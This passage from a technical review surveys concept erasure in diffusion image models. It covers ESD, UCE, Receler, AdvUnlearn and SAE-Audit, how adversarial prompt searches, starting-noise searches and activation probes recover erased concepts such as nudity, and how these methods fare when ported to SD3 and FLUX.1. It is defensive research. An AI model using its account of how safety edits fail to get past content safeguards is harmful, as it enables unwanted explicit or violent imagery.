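Most of the removal rates reported so far come from entering a prompt that should produce the concept and checking whether the concept appears. An edited model can pass this test either because it has lost the ability to draw the concept or because the prompt no longer triggers that ability. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025; a different group from the one that developed MACE) point out that a diffusion model also produces a coherent picture when the prompt is a random string of letters. If a model edited to remove churches answers the prompt "church" with a meadow, it may have lost the ability to draw churches, or it may be responding to the word as it would to a random string.

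UCE and ESD-x edit only cross-attention and leave most of the U-Net unchanged, which gives some reason to suspect that they remove the model's response to a word but not the underlying concept. Since 2023, several research groups have recovered erased concepts from edited models without changing their weights. Further training can also undo an edit, whether or not it is malicious, but the audits described here do not involve further training.

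If a company runs an edited model on its own servers and accepts only typed prompts, it may be enough to stop those prompts from producing the concept. Whether the concept is gone from the model matters more if users can upload pictures for editing, and most if the company publishes the weights.

### Ordinary and adversarial prompts

*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested three erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten everyday classes such as airplanes, birds and trucks. The ordinary prompts named the class in five wordings, each run with 30 seeds, for a total of 150 images per class. The adversarial prompts came from an automated search for wordings that bring an erased concept back. An object detector checked whether each image contained the class.

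| | Concept appears, ordinary prompts | Concept appears, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 96.1% | 95.0% |
| ESD | 26.5% | 66.7% |
| UCE | 18.5% | 36.9% |
| Receler | 15.0% | 14.8% |

The adversarial prompts were no better than the ordinary ones at making the unmodified model draw the class, so the increases for ESD and UCE must come from gaps in the edits rather than from stronger prompts. Receler, which was trained against such prompts, has no measurable gap here.

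The results behind these averages varied widely between classes. On ordinary prompts, automobiles still appeared in 59.3% of images after ESD, 44.0% after UCE and 50.7% after Receler, compared with 10.0%, 3.3% and 2.7% for birds. Weng and colleagues suggest that automobiles are harder to remove because they vary so much in appearance. Excluding automobiles would lower Receler's average to 11.0%.

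A high rate in this test proves that text can still produce the concept, but a low rate shows only that this search failed, and a search that uses the edited model's weights may find more. *Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the method, reports both kinds of search. On the same ten classes, a search with access to the weights brought the concept back in 13.7% of images, so Receler's protection held up well. For nudity, the rate was 1.1% without access to the weights and 31.2% with it. Violence came back in 59.2% of images even without access, perhaps because it covers so many kinds of picture. A method that reliably removes trucks may be much less reliable for the content that safety teams worry about.

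Weng and colleagues also tested the kinds of non-text input that image-editing and personalisation tools use. All three methods did much worse on these inputs, which suggests that Receler's training had blocked text prompts from producing the concept without removing the concept itself. They propose a run-time addition that finds the part of the image where the concept is forming and replaces it with fresh noise. In the hardest setting, this reduced how often the concept appeared by at least 40 percentage points for each method.

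### Why adversarial training helps

ESD trains only on the concept's name, so it does not directly control what the model draws for other prompts with the same meaning but different prompt vectors. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model that still draws jeeps after "car" has been erased.

Adversarial training, which researchers first used to make image classifiers more robust, makes a removed concept harder to recover. The training code searches for prompt vectors that still produce the concept, adjusts the model to suppress it for those vectors too, and then repeats the search on the adjusted model. Each search has to find different vectors, so after many rounds the edit covers a range of texts close to the concept's name.

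Receler freezes the original weights and adds a small network after each cross-attention layer, with 0.37% as many parameters as the U-Net. It trains these additions towards ESD's target, with a penalty for changing the image outside the area where the model attends strongly to the concept's name. Huang and colleagues tested the method with and without each component, using 50 paraphrases per class written by ChatGPT, such as a prompt about a stealth bomber for "airplane".

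| Version | Erased class still appears | Other classes still appear |
|---|---|---|
| ESD's target, training the whole model | 39.4% | 75.2% |
| Added networks only | 34.9% | 77.4% |
| Added networks and area penalty | 26.3% | 79.8% |
| Added networks and adversarial training | 20.9% | 76.2% |
| All three | 17.6% | 82.1% |

Adversarial training lowers the first figure by 14 points without the area penalty and by about 9 with it. The penalty alone also lowers it by about 9 points, although it is meant to protect the rest of the picture. Part of Receler's lead over ESD in M-ErasureBench may therefore not come from adversarial training. But these paraphrases are ordinary English, and adversarial training may well contribute more when the prompts are adversarial.

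Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, studied what this kind of training costs. They erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD, with and without adversarial prompts in training, and then attacked both models with an automated prompt search. Adversarial training reduced the attack success rate from 73.2% to 43.5%, but it worsened the FID from 18.2 to 26.5. (The unmodified model's FID was 16.7.) Their own method, AdvUnlearn, therefore adds a second term to the loss:

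L = L_ESD(θ, c*) + γ E ‖ε_θ(z_t, c̃) − ε_θ₀(z_t, c̃)‖²

Here θ denotes the weights being trained and θ₀ the original weights. The prompt c* is the most effective adversarial prompt found against the current weights, and c̃ is a harmless prompt from a separate list. The first term is ESD's loss, applied to c* instead of the concept's name. The second term penalises any change in the model's predictions for harmless prompts, and γ sets the balance between the two terms.

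Zhang and colleagues found that adversarial training worked better on the text encoder than on the U-Net. Other models that use the same encoder can also load the protected version. But AdvUnlearn doesn't change the U-Net, which generates the image, so that network can still draw everything it could before. However well AdvUnlearn resists adversarial prompts, it can only block the path from the text. The broader block also has a drawback, as the damage to similar artists' styles in EraseBench showed.

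### What the starting noise shows

*Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, by Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), starts from images instead of prompts. For each existing picture of an erased concept, they searched for a starting latent from which an edited copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 would produce nearly the same picture, and measured how typical that latent was of random noise. They argued that if the concept were gone, no typical latent should reproduce the picture well.

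They measured this with the negative log-likelihood. For a latent z of n independent standard normal numbers, it is

NLL(z) = (n/2) ln 2π + ½‖z‖²

With n = 16,384, as in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the first term is always about 15,056. The second averages n/2 = 8,192, so random latents score about 23,248, with a standard deviation of about 91. A score's distance from this usual range is what matters, since a lower score is not necessarily better. A latent of all zeros has the lowest possible score, 15,056, but it produces a poor picture because the model wasn't trained on anything like it.

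Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore calculated how far the scores for pictures of the erased concept were from the scores for random noise, and divided this by the corresponding distance for ordinary photographs from COCO. A ratio near 1 means the edited model treats pictures of the erased concept much like any others, and a high ratio means they have become unusual to the model. In the paper's illustration of a successful erasure, the ratio is 43.

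They tested nine erasure methods on up to six concepts each: nudity, Van Gogh, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench (a fish). The highest ratio was 2.49, for parachutes after ESD, and many edited models had about the same ratio as the unmodified one. The copies were close to the originals, with an average error per pixel of at most about 6% of the brightness range. In a further test, they found at least ten starting latents for each picture that were far apart, so blocking one would achieve little.

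These results are less conclusive than they look. The formula depends only on ‖z‖, the length of the latent, so a latent can count as "likely" even if random sampling would practically never produce its pattern. The test also starts with a picture of the concept, and a sufficiently flexible image model might copy pictures of things that it could not draw unaided.

Rusanovsky and colleagues address the second concern by cutting a picture of a church into small squares and shuffling them. The edited model could copy even the shuffled picture, though much less accurately. The latent for the shuffled picture scored about 23,890, roughly seven standard deviations above the average for random noise, while the latent for the intact church scored about 23,050, roughly two below that average. The score is therefore sensitive to strange images, but shuffled squares are far stranger than a picture of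 an unfamiliar building. A model trained without any pictures of churches would be a better comparison. Without one, the study shows that the edited models can still render such pictures, but not that they remember the concept.

### Avoidance and destruction

Lu and colleagues propose two ways an erasure method might work. In *guidance-based avoidance*, the edit changes where the prompt steers the image but leaves the model able to draw the concept. In *destruction-based removal*, the edit makes images of the concept improbable whatever the prompt. If the erased concept is churches and a half-denoised image already contains the outline of one, a model edited by avoidance will still finish the building, while a model edited by destruction should turn it into something else.

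To tell the two apart, Lu and colleagues applied seven methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested them on ten objects and three painters' styles. The methods included ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, and RECE, which repeats a UCE-style edit for text vectors that still produce the concept. STEREO uses adversarial training. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training so that the denoiser becomes worse at generating the concept. The task vector method fine-tunes a copy of the model to draw the concept more readily, then changes the original's weights in the opposite direction.

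The table shows the share of images in which a classifier recognised the concept. For the third column, the unmodified model started generating each image and the edited model finished it.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Input found by automated search | Completing a begun picture | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
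| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 75.0% |

All seven methods appear to work on ordinary prompts. Their results on the other tests differ widely, and the methods that best resist recovery of the erased concept also do the most harm to unrelated concepts. General damage does not fully explain this resistance, since the model edited by gradient ascent still draws about half of the unrelated concepts recognisably but almost never the erased one.

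Lu and colleagues also tracked what each model generated in place of the concept as the edit became stronger. With gradient ascent and the task vector method, the replacements usually settled on one nearby concept. With ESD, they varied as they would with an empty prompt. This fits the theory, because a model that still follows its guidance but can no longer generate the concept should produce the nearest one it can. However, a method that assigns a fixed replacement can produce the same consistency through avoidance, so the pattern is only supporting evidence.

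The two categories are not clear-cut. STEREO withstood the automated search but often completed a picture that the original model had begun. The task vector method withstood both tests but filled in a missing part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* recognisably. In some cases, random disturbances during generation brought back a concept that the automated searches had missed. Because a model can pass several tests and fail the next, low figures throughout the table make destruction more plausible but don't prove it. High figures are stronger evidence that the concept remains, at least in the automated search, where the edited model generates the whole picture itself. In the completion test, some of the concept may already be in the unfinished image.

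The study covers no sexual or violent content, and Lu and colleagues leave abstract concepts such as violence to other researchers. The study also leaves open how much a perfect method should remove. For example, someone who wants to remove Van Gogh's style may or may not want to remove Edvard Munch's too.

### SAE-Audit: comparing the edited model with the original

The most detailed of these audits, *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026), compares the internal activations of edited copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with those of the original. It does this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that breaks down activations into a small number of patterns, or features, from a large dictionary. The method, SAE-Audit, needs the weights of both models. The paper tests six erasure methods (ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, MACE, SPEED and SDErasure) on 13 concepts: four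 objects, four painters' styles, four copyrighted characters or logos, and nudity.

Researchers with access to the original model can check that there is a removed concept to recover. A test prompt counted only if the original model generated the concept and the edited model did not. Of the 78 combinations of method and concept, 67 had enough usable prompts. In the other 11, the edited model still generated the concept too often.

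The comparison also shows which internal responses the edit weakened, which tests of finished images alone cannot do. Shi and colleagues gave the original and edited models pairs of prompts that differed only in the concept, such as a cat and a dog on the same pavement. They identified features that responded less to the concept after the edit, supplied the original model's responses for those features to the edited model, and checked whether the concept returned in new scenes. In one version of the audit, the concept returned in 22% of images on average, compared with 4% when they did the same with features the edit had left intact.

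Strongly altering a network's activations changes its images, and a changed image can trigger a detector by accident. Shi and colleagues therefore repeated each test with the same number of randomly chosen features, to which they assigned the same values in shuffled order. They counted a concept as recovered only if its detection rate was at least 20 percentage points above the rate for random features and a statistical test confirmed the difference. For bicycles erased with SDErasure, the random features alone triggered the detector in 44% of images, which an audit without this control could have mistaken for recovery.

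By this standard, the concept returned in 21 of 23 combinations for objects and all 5 for nudity, but in only 9 of 20 for characters and logos and 5 of 19 for styles. Of the 13 concepts, 9 could be recovered after removal with UCE, 8 with ESD-x and 5 with ESD-u. This roughly agrees with Lu and colleagues, who also found ESD-u harder to reverse than UCE and ESD-x, which change only cross-attention.

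All five style recoveries were of the pointillist Georges Seurat, under different erasure methods. Even these are doubtful, because the detector was apparently responding to dots of paint. When Shi and colleagues added "a pointillist painting" to the labels it could choose from, the rate for Seurat fell from 94% to 19% after ESD-x and from 78% to 22% after UCE. A simpler intervention, which did not select individual features, restored the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner, where SAE-Audit had mostly failed, so the weak results for styles do not show that erasure works better on them.

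The total of 40 recoveries in 67 combinations is probably too high. Shi and colleagues ran two versions of the audit, which intervened in different parts of the network, and counted a combination if either succeeded. Separately, the versions recovered 22 and 37. Some test results had also influenced the design, and they call this part of the work exploratory. They then rebuilt the test for cats erased with UCE, fixed every setting in advance and generated new scenes. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images, compared with none for the random features. This difference of about 15 points is below their 20-point threshold. The rate in the earlier test was 76%, but the new test was harder because it kept the prompts on which the original model failed. The original model scored only 21 of 48.

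Three people also judged 20 images from each condition. They recognised a cat in 12 images from the intervention, 2 from the same intervention with random features, 1 from the edited model alone and 18 from the original model. This is good evidence that the effect is real for cats and UCE, the only combination they judged.

Shi and colleagues interpret a recovery cautiously because both the feature dictionary and the supplied response come from the original model. The probe may reactivate something that the edit left behind, or it may supply the missing information itself. In one check, they applied an early version of the cat probe to 40 prompts that asked for a dog. A cat appeared in 29 of the images, compared with 3 for random features, which makes the second possibility hard to rule out. A positive result therefore shows that the edited model can still turn this internal signal into a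 picture of the concept, but not how much the model has retained. A negative result rules out only the particular signal and strengths that the researchers tried.

Shi and colleagues ran one small test outside Stable Diffusion, on FLUX.1-schnell, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net. They used a different method to erase the English springer, a dog breed. The detector recognised the breed in 11 of 48 images with the probe, 8 with random features and 6 with neither, compared with 26 for the original model. The average detector score rose slightly more with the probe than with random features, but a difference of three images is too small to show that the audit works on transformers.

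## 2024 to 2026: transformer models, and whether older safety methods work on them

Stable Diffusion 1, 2 and XL all use a U-Net that receives the prompt through cross-attention, and most erasure methods depend on that design. In late 2023, developers of open-weight models began to replace the U-Net with a transformer. PixArt-α, from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab and several universities, was an early, small example. Stability AI followed with Stable Diffusion 3 in 2024. That August, FLUX.1 was released by Black Forest Labs, a new company whose founders include Rombach, Blattmann and Esser, who helped create Stable Diffusion. A safety method written for a U-Net may have nothing to edit in these models, or may run but give very different results.

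### A transformer in place of the U-Net

A transformer processes a sequence of vectors called tokens. These models cut the noisy latent into squares of 2 × 2 positions and convert each square into one token. In Stable Diffusion 3, the latent for a 1024 × 1024 image has 128 × 128 positions, which makes 64 × 64 = 4,096 image tokens. Unlike a U-Net, these transformers keep the same resolution from the first block to the last.

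PixArt-α kept a separate cross-attention layer in each block, where the image tokens attend to the prompt vectors, so methods like UCE can still edit that layer's key and value matrices. Stable Diffusion 3 dropped the layer. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) compared several designs trained on the same 12 million captioned images. The paper's own design, the multimodal diffusion transformer (MM-DiT), performed best, followed by a transformer with cross-attention and then a hybrid of U-Net and transformer.

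| | PixArt-α | Stable Diffusion 3, largest | FLUX.1 [dev] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser parameters | 0.6 billion | 8 billion | 12 billion |
| Text encoders | T5-XXL | CLIP ViT-L, OpenCLIP ViT-bigG, T5-XXL | CLIP ViT-L, T5-XXL |
| Route from prompt to image | Cross-attention | Joint attention and a summary vector | Joint attention and a summary vector |
| The network predicts | Noise | Velocity | Velocity |

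The latents also became larger. Esser and colleagues tested encoders that store 4, 8 or 16 values per position. They chose 16 because the FID between original and reconstructed images fell from 2.41 with 4 values to 1.56 with 8 and 1.06 with 16. The latent is now 12 times smaller than the image, compared with 48 times in earlier versions.

The size of these models limits which safety researchers can retrain them. At 16 bytes per weight, full fine-tuning needs about 128 GB of memory for an 8-billion-parameter denoiser and 192 GB for FLUX.1, not counting the text encoders. Most erasure work on FLUX.1 therefore trains a LoRA or a few chosen layers.

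### Rectified flow

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 learn by rectified flow, which mixes a clean latent x and noise e along a straight line:

z_t = (1 − t)x + t e

At t = 0 the mixture is the image and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The velocity, meaning the rate at which z_t changes as t grows, is the same all along the line:

dz_t/dt = e − x

The network sees z_t, the time t and the prompt c, and training minimises the squared error of its predicted velocity:

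L = E ‖v_θ(z_t, t, c) − (e − x)‖²

For a single number with x = 0.5, e = −1.1 and t = 0.25, z_t = 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × (−1.1) = 0.10, and the target velocity is −1.6.

To generate an image, the sampler starts from noise at t = 1 and repeatedly subtracts the predicted velocity times the step size. In the example, one step of 0.25 gives 0.10 + 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.5, the clean value. (Some authors run time the other way. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, puts noise at 0 and the image at 1, which reverses the sign of the velocity.)

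The network needs several steps to generate an image because its path from noise to image bends. This happens because many pairs of image and noise lead to nearly the same mixture, and the network can only predict the average of their velocities. *Image Generation Models* explains that retraining a model on pairs of its own starting noise and finished images makes the paths straighter. Larger models also lose less quality when they use fewer steps. When Esser and colleagues cut the number of steps from 50 to 5, the CLIP score fell by 2.7% for their largest model and by 4.3% for a much smaller one.

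Esser and colleagues trained models with 61 variants of the training objective on two datasets and ranked them under many sampling settings. Plain rectified flow, with t drawn evenly between 0 and 1, had an average rank of 5.67, behind the noise prediction used in Stable Diffusion 1, at 2.88. When they drew values near the middle more often, rectified flow ranked ahead of both, at 1.54. Prediction is harder near the middle because close to either end, the mixture is almost all image or almost all noise, and the best guess for the other part is its average.

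A velocity prediction contains the same information as a noise prediction, because

e = z_t + (1 − t)v

In the example, 0.10 + 0.75 × (−1.6) = −1.1, which is the noise that went in.

### Words and image patches in one sequence

MM-DiT puts the prompt and the picture into a single sequence. Stable Diffusion 3 has 154 text tokens and 4,096 image tokens, and each block computes attention over all 4,250 of them:

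softmax([Q_text; Q_image][K_text; K_image]ᵀ/√d) · [V_text; V_image]

The semicolons mean that one set of vectors is stacked on the other. Image tokens still attend to text tokens, as in cross-attention, but text tokens now also attend to image tokens, and each kind attends to itself. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 3*, this two-way attention improves the model's comprehension of prompts and the lettering in its pictures.

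The exchange also affects methods that edit weights. In Stable Diffusion 1, every layer receives the same prompt vectors at every denoising step, whereas in MM-DiT every block updates them. Halfway through the network, the vector that began as "church" depends on the rest of the prompt, the partly denoised image and the amount of noise left.

Stable Diffusion 3 processes text and image tokens with separate weights but combines them in the attention calculation. Researchers call this design a double-stream (or dual-stream) block. FLUX.1 has 19 double-stream blocks followed by 38 single-stream blocks, in which text and image tokens share one set of weights. An edit to a single-stream block therefore changes how the model processes both the text and the image.

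Both models also keep a second route, similar to the one in XL. They combine a summary vector from CLIP with the signal for the time t, and use the result to rescale and shift the values in every block.

### T5 beside CLIP

T5 is a language model that Google trained only on text. The encoder of its largest version, T5-XXL, has 4.7 billion parameters. Esser and colleagues used this encoder with two CLIP encoders and, during training, blanked each encoder's output independently 46.4% of the time. All three outputs were therefore blank about 10% of the time (0.464³), which trained the network to make predictions without a prompt, as classifier-free guidance requires.

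This training also lets a user leave out an encoder. When raters compared images made without T5 to images made with all three encoders, they preferred the ones without T5 50% of the time for looks, 46% for following the prompt and 38% for spelling. CLIP alone is evidently enough for most prompts, so removing a concept from T5 would probably not stop Stable Diffusion 3 from drawing that concept.

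FLUX.1 depends on T5 much more. In its published code, T5 supplies all the text tokens and CLIP supplies only the summary vector.

### Guidance distillation

Black Forest Labs sells access to its stronger model, FLUX.1 [pro], and publishes the weights of FLUX.1 [dev], which it made from [pro] by guidance distillation. Ordinary guidance needs two predictions per step. In guidance distillation, a student network receives the guidance strength w as an extra input and learns to produce the combined result in one pass:

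v_student(z_t, t, c, w) ≈ v_uncond + w(v_cond − v_uncond)

This halves the computation per step, but it also removes the guidance calculation that negative prompts and safe latent diffusion modify. Using either method on FLUX.1 [dev] requires extra passes through the model.

### What the developers disclosed about their data

Esser and colleagues used automatic detectors to remove sexually explicit images from their training data, removed images with low aesthetic scores, and used clustering to remove near-duplicates. They do not identify the dataset or say how strict the detectors were. They also had a vision-language model write new captions for half of the images, and kept the original captions for the rest in case the model did not know some concepts. The mixed captions raised the score on a test of objects, colours, counts and positions from 43.3% to 49.8%.

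Esser and colleagues reported a safety test only for the third filter. On small models with Stable Diffusion 2.1's architecture, they repeated the search for memorised images from *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* and found that removing near-duplicates cut the number of suspected copies to a fifth. They did not report how often Stable Diffusion 3 produces sexual or violent images. In their impact statement, they write that there are many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

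In their preprint, Esser and colleagues promised to release data, code and weights, but in the conference version they wrote only that Stability AI "is considering" it. The company did release weights. Unity's *Scalabilityai*, a download page at an academic computing cluster, lists four versions: 3 Medium, 3.5 Medium, 3.5 Large and 3.5 Large Turbo.

Black Forest Labs disclosed even less about FLUX.1, which it released without a paper and without identifying the training data, so outsiders have to judge the model by its images. In *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) report how often NudeNet flagged images from FLUX.1 [dev] and Stable Diffusion 1.4. On I2P prompts, the rates were 4.5% for FLUX.1 and 17.8% for Stable Diffusion. On a public set of adversarial prompts, they were 88.4% and 95.8%. FLUX.1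 seems much less likely to produce nudity when the prompt doesn't clearly ask for it, but it can still do so. The difference on I2P is probably somewhat inflated, because those prompts came from a gallery of Stable Diffusion images.

### Why U-Net methods need rebuilding

According to *EraseAnything++* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the main obstacle is that neither kind of block in FLUX.1 contains a separate cross-attention layer. ESD-x, UCE and MACE all edit cross-attention layers. UCE's formula also needs a fixed vector for each concept, but in FLUX.1 a concept has one only before the first block, in the text encoders and the layers that feed their output into the transformer.

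*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* takes this way out and applies its calculation to FLUX.1's embedding layers. Where UCE tries to keep the error on preserved concepts small, *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* allows only changes that leave every preserved vector exactly where it was:

(W − W_old) c_j = 0 for every preserved concept c_j

In the earlier two-dimensional example for UCE, protecting both (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) this way would rule out every edit, because the two vectors span the plane. The method therefore needs either a short preserve list or a looser condition for the less important directions.

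Across ten object classes, a classifier recognised the target object in 90.6% of images from the original FLUX.1, 23.9% after UCE and 1.0% after the new method. UCE reduced recognition to 6% or less for six of the objects, but the classifier still recognised golf balls, gas pumps and churches in 63% to 76% of images. Recognition of objects that were not targeted fell by an average of only 2.2 percentage points under UCE and 0.6 under the new method. Because an edit this early acts on the words themselves, it may be less effective against a prompt that describes a church without naming it.

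T5 also complicates the several erasure methods that search for words close to the target, either to erase them too or to protect them. Fan and colleagues looked for the nearest neighbours of "nude" among more than 30,000 entries in T5's vocabulary and got "lean", "deer" and "girl". They conclude that T5 represents sentences, whereas CLIP works at the level of words. This probably overstates the difference, since MACE had already reported that CLIP also spreads a word's meaning over its neighbours. The test does show that a single word's vector in T5 is a poor guide to related words, but not that T5 fails to convey nudity, since FLUX.1 draws it on request. Searches in T5's space also take more computation, because its output for a prompt has 256 × 4,096 numbers, about 18 times as many as CLIP's 77 × 768.

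The change from noise to velocity is a much smaller obstacle than some papers suggest. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* leaves ESD out of its FLUX.1 test as incompatible, because ESD works on predicted noise. But replacing each noise prediction in ESD's target with z_t + (1 − t)v gives

e_target = z_t + (1 − t)[v_uncond − η(v_cond − v_uncond)]

The bracket is ESD's own formula with velocities in place of noise, and Fan and colleagues train towards exactly this target.

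Distillation multiplies the effect of η by w. With an empty prompt, the guided and unguided predictions are the same for any w. With the concept's name as the prompt, the student's prediction is w times as far from the empty-prompt prediction as an undistilled model's would be. If training runs at w = 3.5, η = 2 is therefore as strong as η = 7 on an undistilled model. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the ESD paper found that raising η above 1 erased slightly more but did much more damage.

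### EraseAnything++: training a LoRA for FLUX.1

Fan and colleagues adapt ESD and add several terms to its loss. They train a small LoRA for 1,000 steps on the matrices that produce queries and keys for the text tokens in the double-stream blocks. To remove the concept, the loss combines ESD's target, expressed in velocities, with a penalty on attention to the concept's tokens. The training code shuffles the words of the prompt so that the model cannot just learn to ignore one position.

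Two further terms protect everything else. The first keeps predictions for unrelated prompts unchanged. The second compares attention patterns: the pattern for "nude" should become more like those for unrelated words, which a language model picks, and less like the pattern for a synonym. (The formula as printed would do the opposite when minimised, so its fraction is presumably upside down.)

Erasing and protecting often pull the weights in opposite directions. Instead of fixing the balance in advance, Fan and colleagues minimise L_erase + λL_protect and adjust λ after each step:

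λ_new = max(0, λ − β[(L_protect,before − L_protect,after)/α + ε])

Here α is the learning rate, β sets how fast λ changes, and ε is the tolerated damage. If the protection loss rises by more than αε in one step, the term in square brackets becomes negative and λ increases, so the next step protects more.

They generated an image for each of the 4,703 I2P prompts and counted the exposed body parts that NudeNet detected. The last column leaves out armpits, bellies, feet and male chests, which make up two thirds of the detections for the unmodified model.

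| Method on FLUX.1 [dev] | All detections | FID on COCO | CLIP score | Female breasts, buttocks and genitals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 605 | 21.32 | 30.87 | 200 |
| ESD-x | 506 | 23.08 | 28.44 | 175 |
| ESD-u | 312 | 22.48 | 28.07 | 87 |
| MACE | 256 | 24.15 | 29.52 | 94 |
| AdvUnlearn | 203 | 22.37 | 29.13 | 60 |
| UCE | 173 | 30.71 | 24.56 | 50 |
| EraseAnything++ | 182 | 21.67 | 30.35 | 40 |

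UCE has the lowest total but clearly damages the model. EraseAnything++ comes close to that total with almost no loss on COCO, and it has the lowest total if only the more explicit body parts are counted. Its resistance to adversarial prompts is less impressive. Fan and colleagues write that it has the lowest attack success rate on every benchmark, but in their own table it is lowest on one of four, and its rates range from 23% to 86%.

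### Differential Vector Erasure: correcting the velocity

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Vector Erasure*, leave the weights alone and change the velocity during generation. At each step, FLUX.1 makes three predictions: one for the user's prompt, one for the unwanted concept and one for a harmless anchor, such as "a painting" when the concept is a painter's style. The difference between the last two gives a direction from the concept to the anchor:

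Δv = v_anchor − v_concept

The method then measures how far the user's velocity points along that direction:

s = v_user · Δv/‖Δv‖

A strongly negative s means that the image is heading towards the concept. If s falls below a threshold τ, the sampler adds γ(τ − s) times the unit vector Δv/‖Δv‖ to the user's velocity. Otherwise, it leaves the velocity unchanged. Zhang and colleagues, who define velocity as pointing from noise to image, set τ = −15 and γ = 3. With s = −25, the correction is 3 × 10 = 30, which moves s to +5. At each step, the method applies or withholds the correction for the whole image, whereas safe latent diffusion does so separately for each number in the latent.

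The threshold provides most of the protection for other content. On I2P, the method left 146 detections, with an FID of 21.70. With τ = 0, it left 52, but the FID rose to 23.66. When Zhang and colleagues added the correction to every image without any test, at a lower γ of 2, 22 detections remained and the FID was 41.54.

Three predictions take three times as long, so the time per image rose from 5.45 to 16.37 seconds. Correcting only the first 8 of 28 steps reduced it to 8.56 seconds, with 212 detections. Computing Δv in advance from two sample prompts took almost no extra time, but gave 226 detections and an FID of 25.27. A company could accept these drawbacks on its own servers, where users cannot switch the correction off.

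### HiRM: replacing only the CLIP encoder

Lee and colleagues use the fact that many models share the same CLIP encoder. Their method, HiRM, retrains only the encoder's first block, where earlier studies had located visual attributes, but sets its target at the last block, where the words of a prompt have combined into a meaning. For prompts about nudity, one version pulls each token's final vector h_i towards a random unit vector r_i, scaled by a constant k:

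L = (1/n) Σ ‖h_i − k r_i‖²

Lee and colleagues then loaded the edited encoder into FLUX.1 [dev] without further training. They report "nearly a 50% reduction in nudity generation" with no change in CLIP score. That figure applies to the three sets of adversarial prompts from one source, on which the rates fell by 49% to 57%. On the ordinary I2P prompts, the rate fell by 28%, from 4.49% to 3.23%.

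The same edit had worked much better on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where it cut the I2P rate from 17.80% to 0.96%. This gap is the clearest measurement of how much effectiveness an erasure method can lose between architectures. The likely reason is that CLIP supplies all the text vectors in version 1.4 but only a summary in FLUX.1, where the request can still reach the image model through T5. FLUX.2 has no CLIP encoder, so the edited encoder would be useless there.

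HiRM works better as an addition to another method. When Lee and colleagues combined it with EraseAnything, the 2025 forerunner of EraseAnything++, the I2P rate fell from 2.64% with EraseAnything alone to 1.57%. On one adversarial set, the rate fell from 29.5% to 3.2%. It makes sense that edits to the encoder and the denoiser complement each other, because blocking one route leaves the other open.

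### Are the ported methods fair baselines?

All these papers compare a new method with older ones that had to be adapted to FLUX.1. The table shows how much of the unmodified model's nudity remained after each method, calculated from the published figures. Fan and colleagues counted body parts, and the others counted flagged images. Cells with two numbers give results for two versions.

| Test | ESD | Concept Ablation | UCE | EraseAnything | The paper's own method |
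|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, I2P | 84%, 52% | 57%, 64% | 29% | 33% | 30% |
| Lee and colleagues, I2P | 65% | 41% | 73% | 59% | 72% |
| Zhang and colleagues, I2P | 57% | 40% | | 58% | 30% |
| Lee and colleagues, adversarial | 46% | 13% | 74% | 33% | 43% |
| Zhang and colleagues, adversarial | 62% | 59% | | 60% | 5% |

Among the older methods, UCE removes the most nudity in the first row and the least in the second. In the comparison by Fan and colleagues, UCE's CLIP score fell from 30.87 to 24.56, which suggests that they edited the model too hard. Lee and colleagues kept UCE's default settings and the score did not fall, which suggests that their edit was too gentle. The conflicting UCE results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 seem to have a similar cause.

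Results for Concept Ablation, a method from 2023, conflict. EraseAnything easily beat it in the comparison by Fan and colleagues, some of whom had developed EraseAnything. But in both of the other papers, Concept Ablation left less nudity on I2P than EraseAnything did. It also beat HiRM on every nudity test that Lee and colleagues ran on FLUX.1, though its CLIP score was slightly lower. So when people other than Fan and colleagues ported Concept Ablation, it was at least as good as these two newer methods.

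The ports are not independent either. Lee and colleagues followed EraseAnything in choosing which layers to train for ESD and Concept Ablation, and Zhang and colleagues took the code for some of their baselines from the EraseAnything team. One team, with its own method to promote, therefore made choices that affect the baselines in all three papers, though sharing code is better than having three incompatible versions of ESD. Despite the shared choices, the results for Concept Ablation on the same adversarial set range from 13% to 59%, so settings or scoring must have differed a good deal.

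Scores for the unmodified model also differ, with NudeNet flagging 4.5% of FLUX.1's I2P images in Lee and colleagues' tests and 8.1% in Zhang and colleagues'. Zhang and colleagues took the starting figure of 605 detections, and most of the baselines in their main I2P table, from the EraseAnything paper, so their drop from 605 to 146 compares two separate experiments. In their own runs, the share of flagged images fell from 8.1% to 2.4%, which supports the result fairly well.

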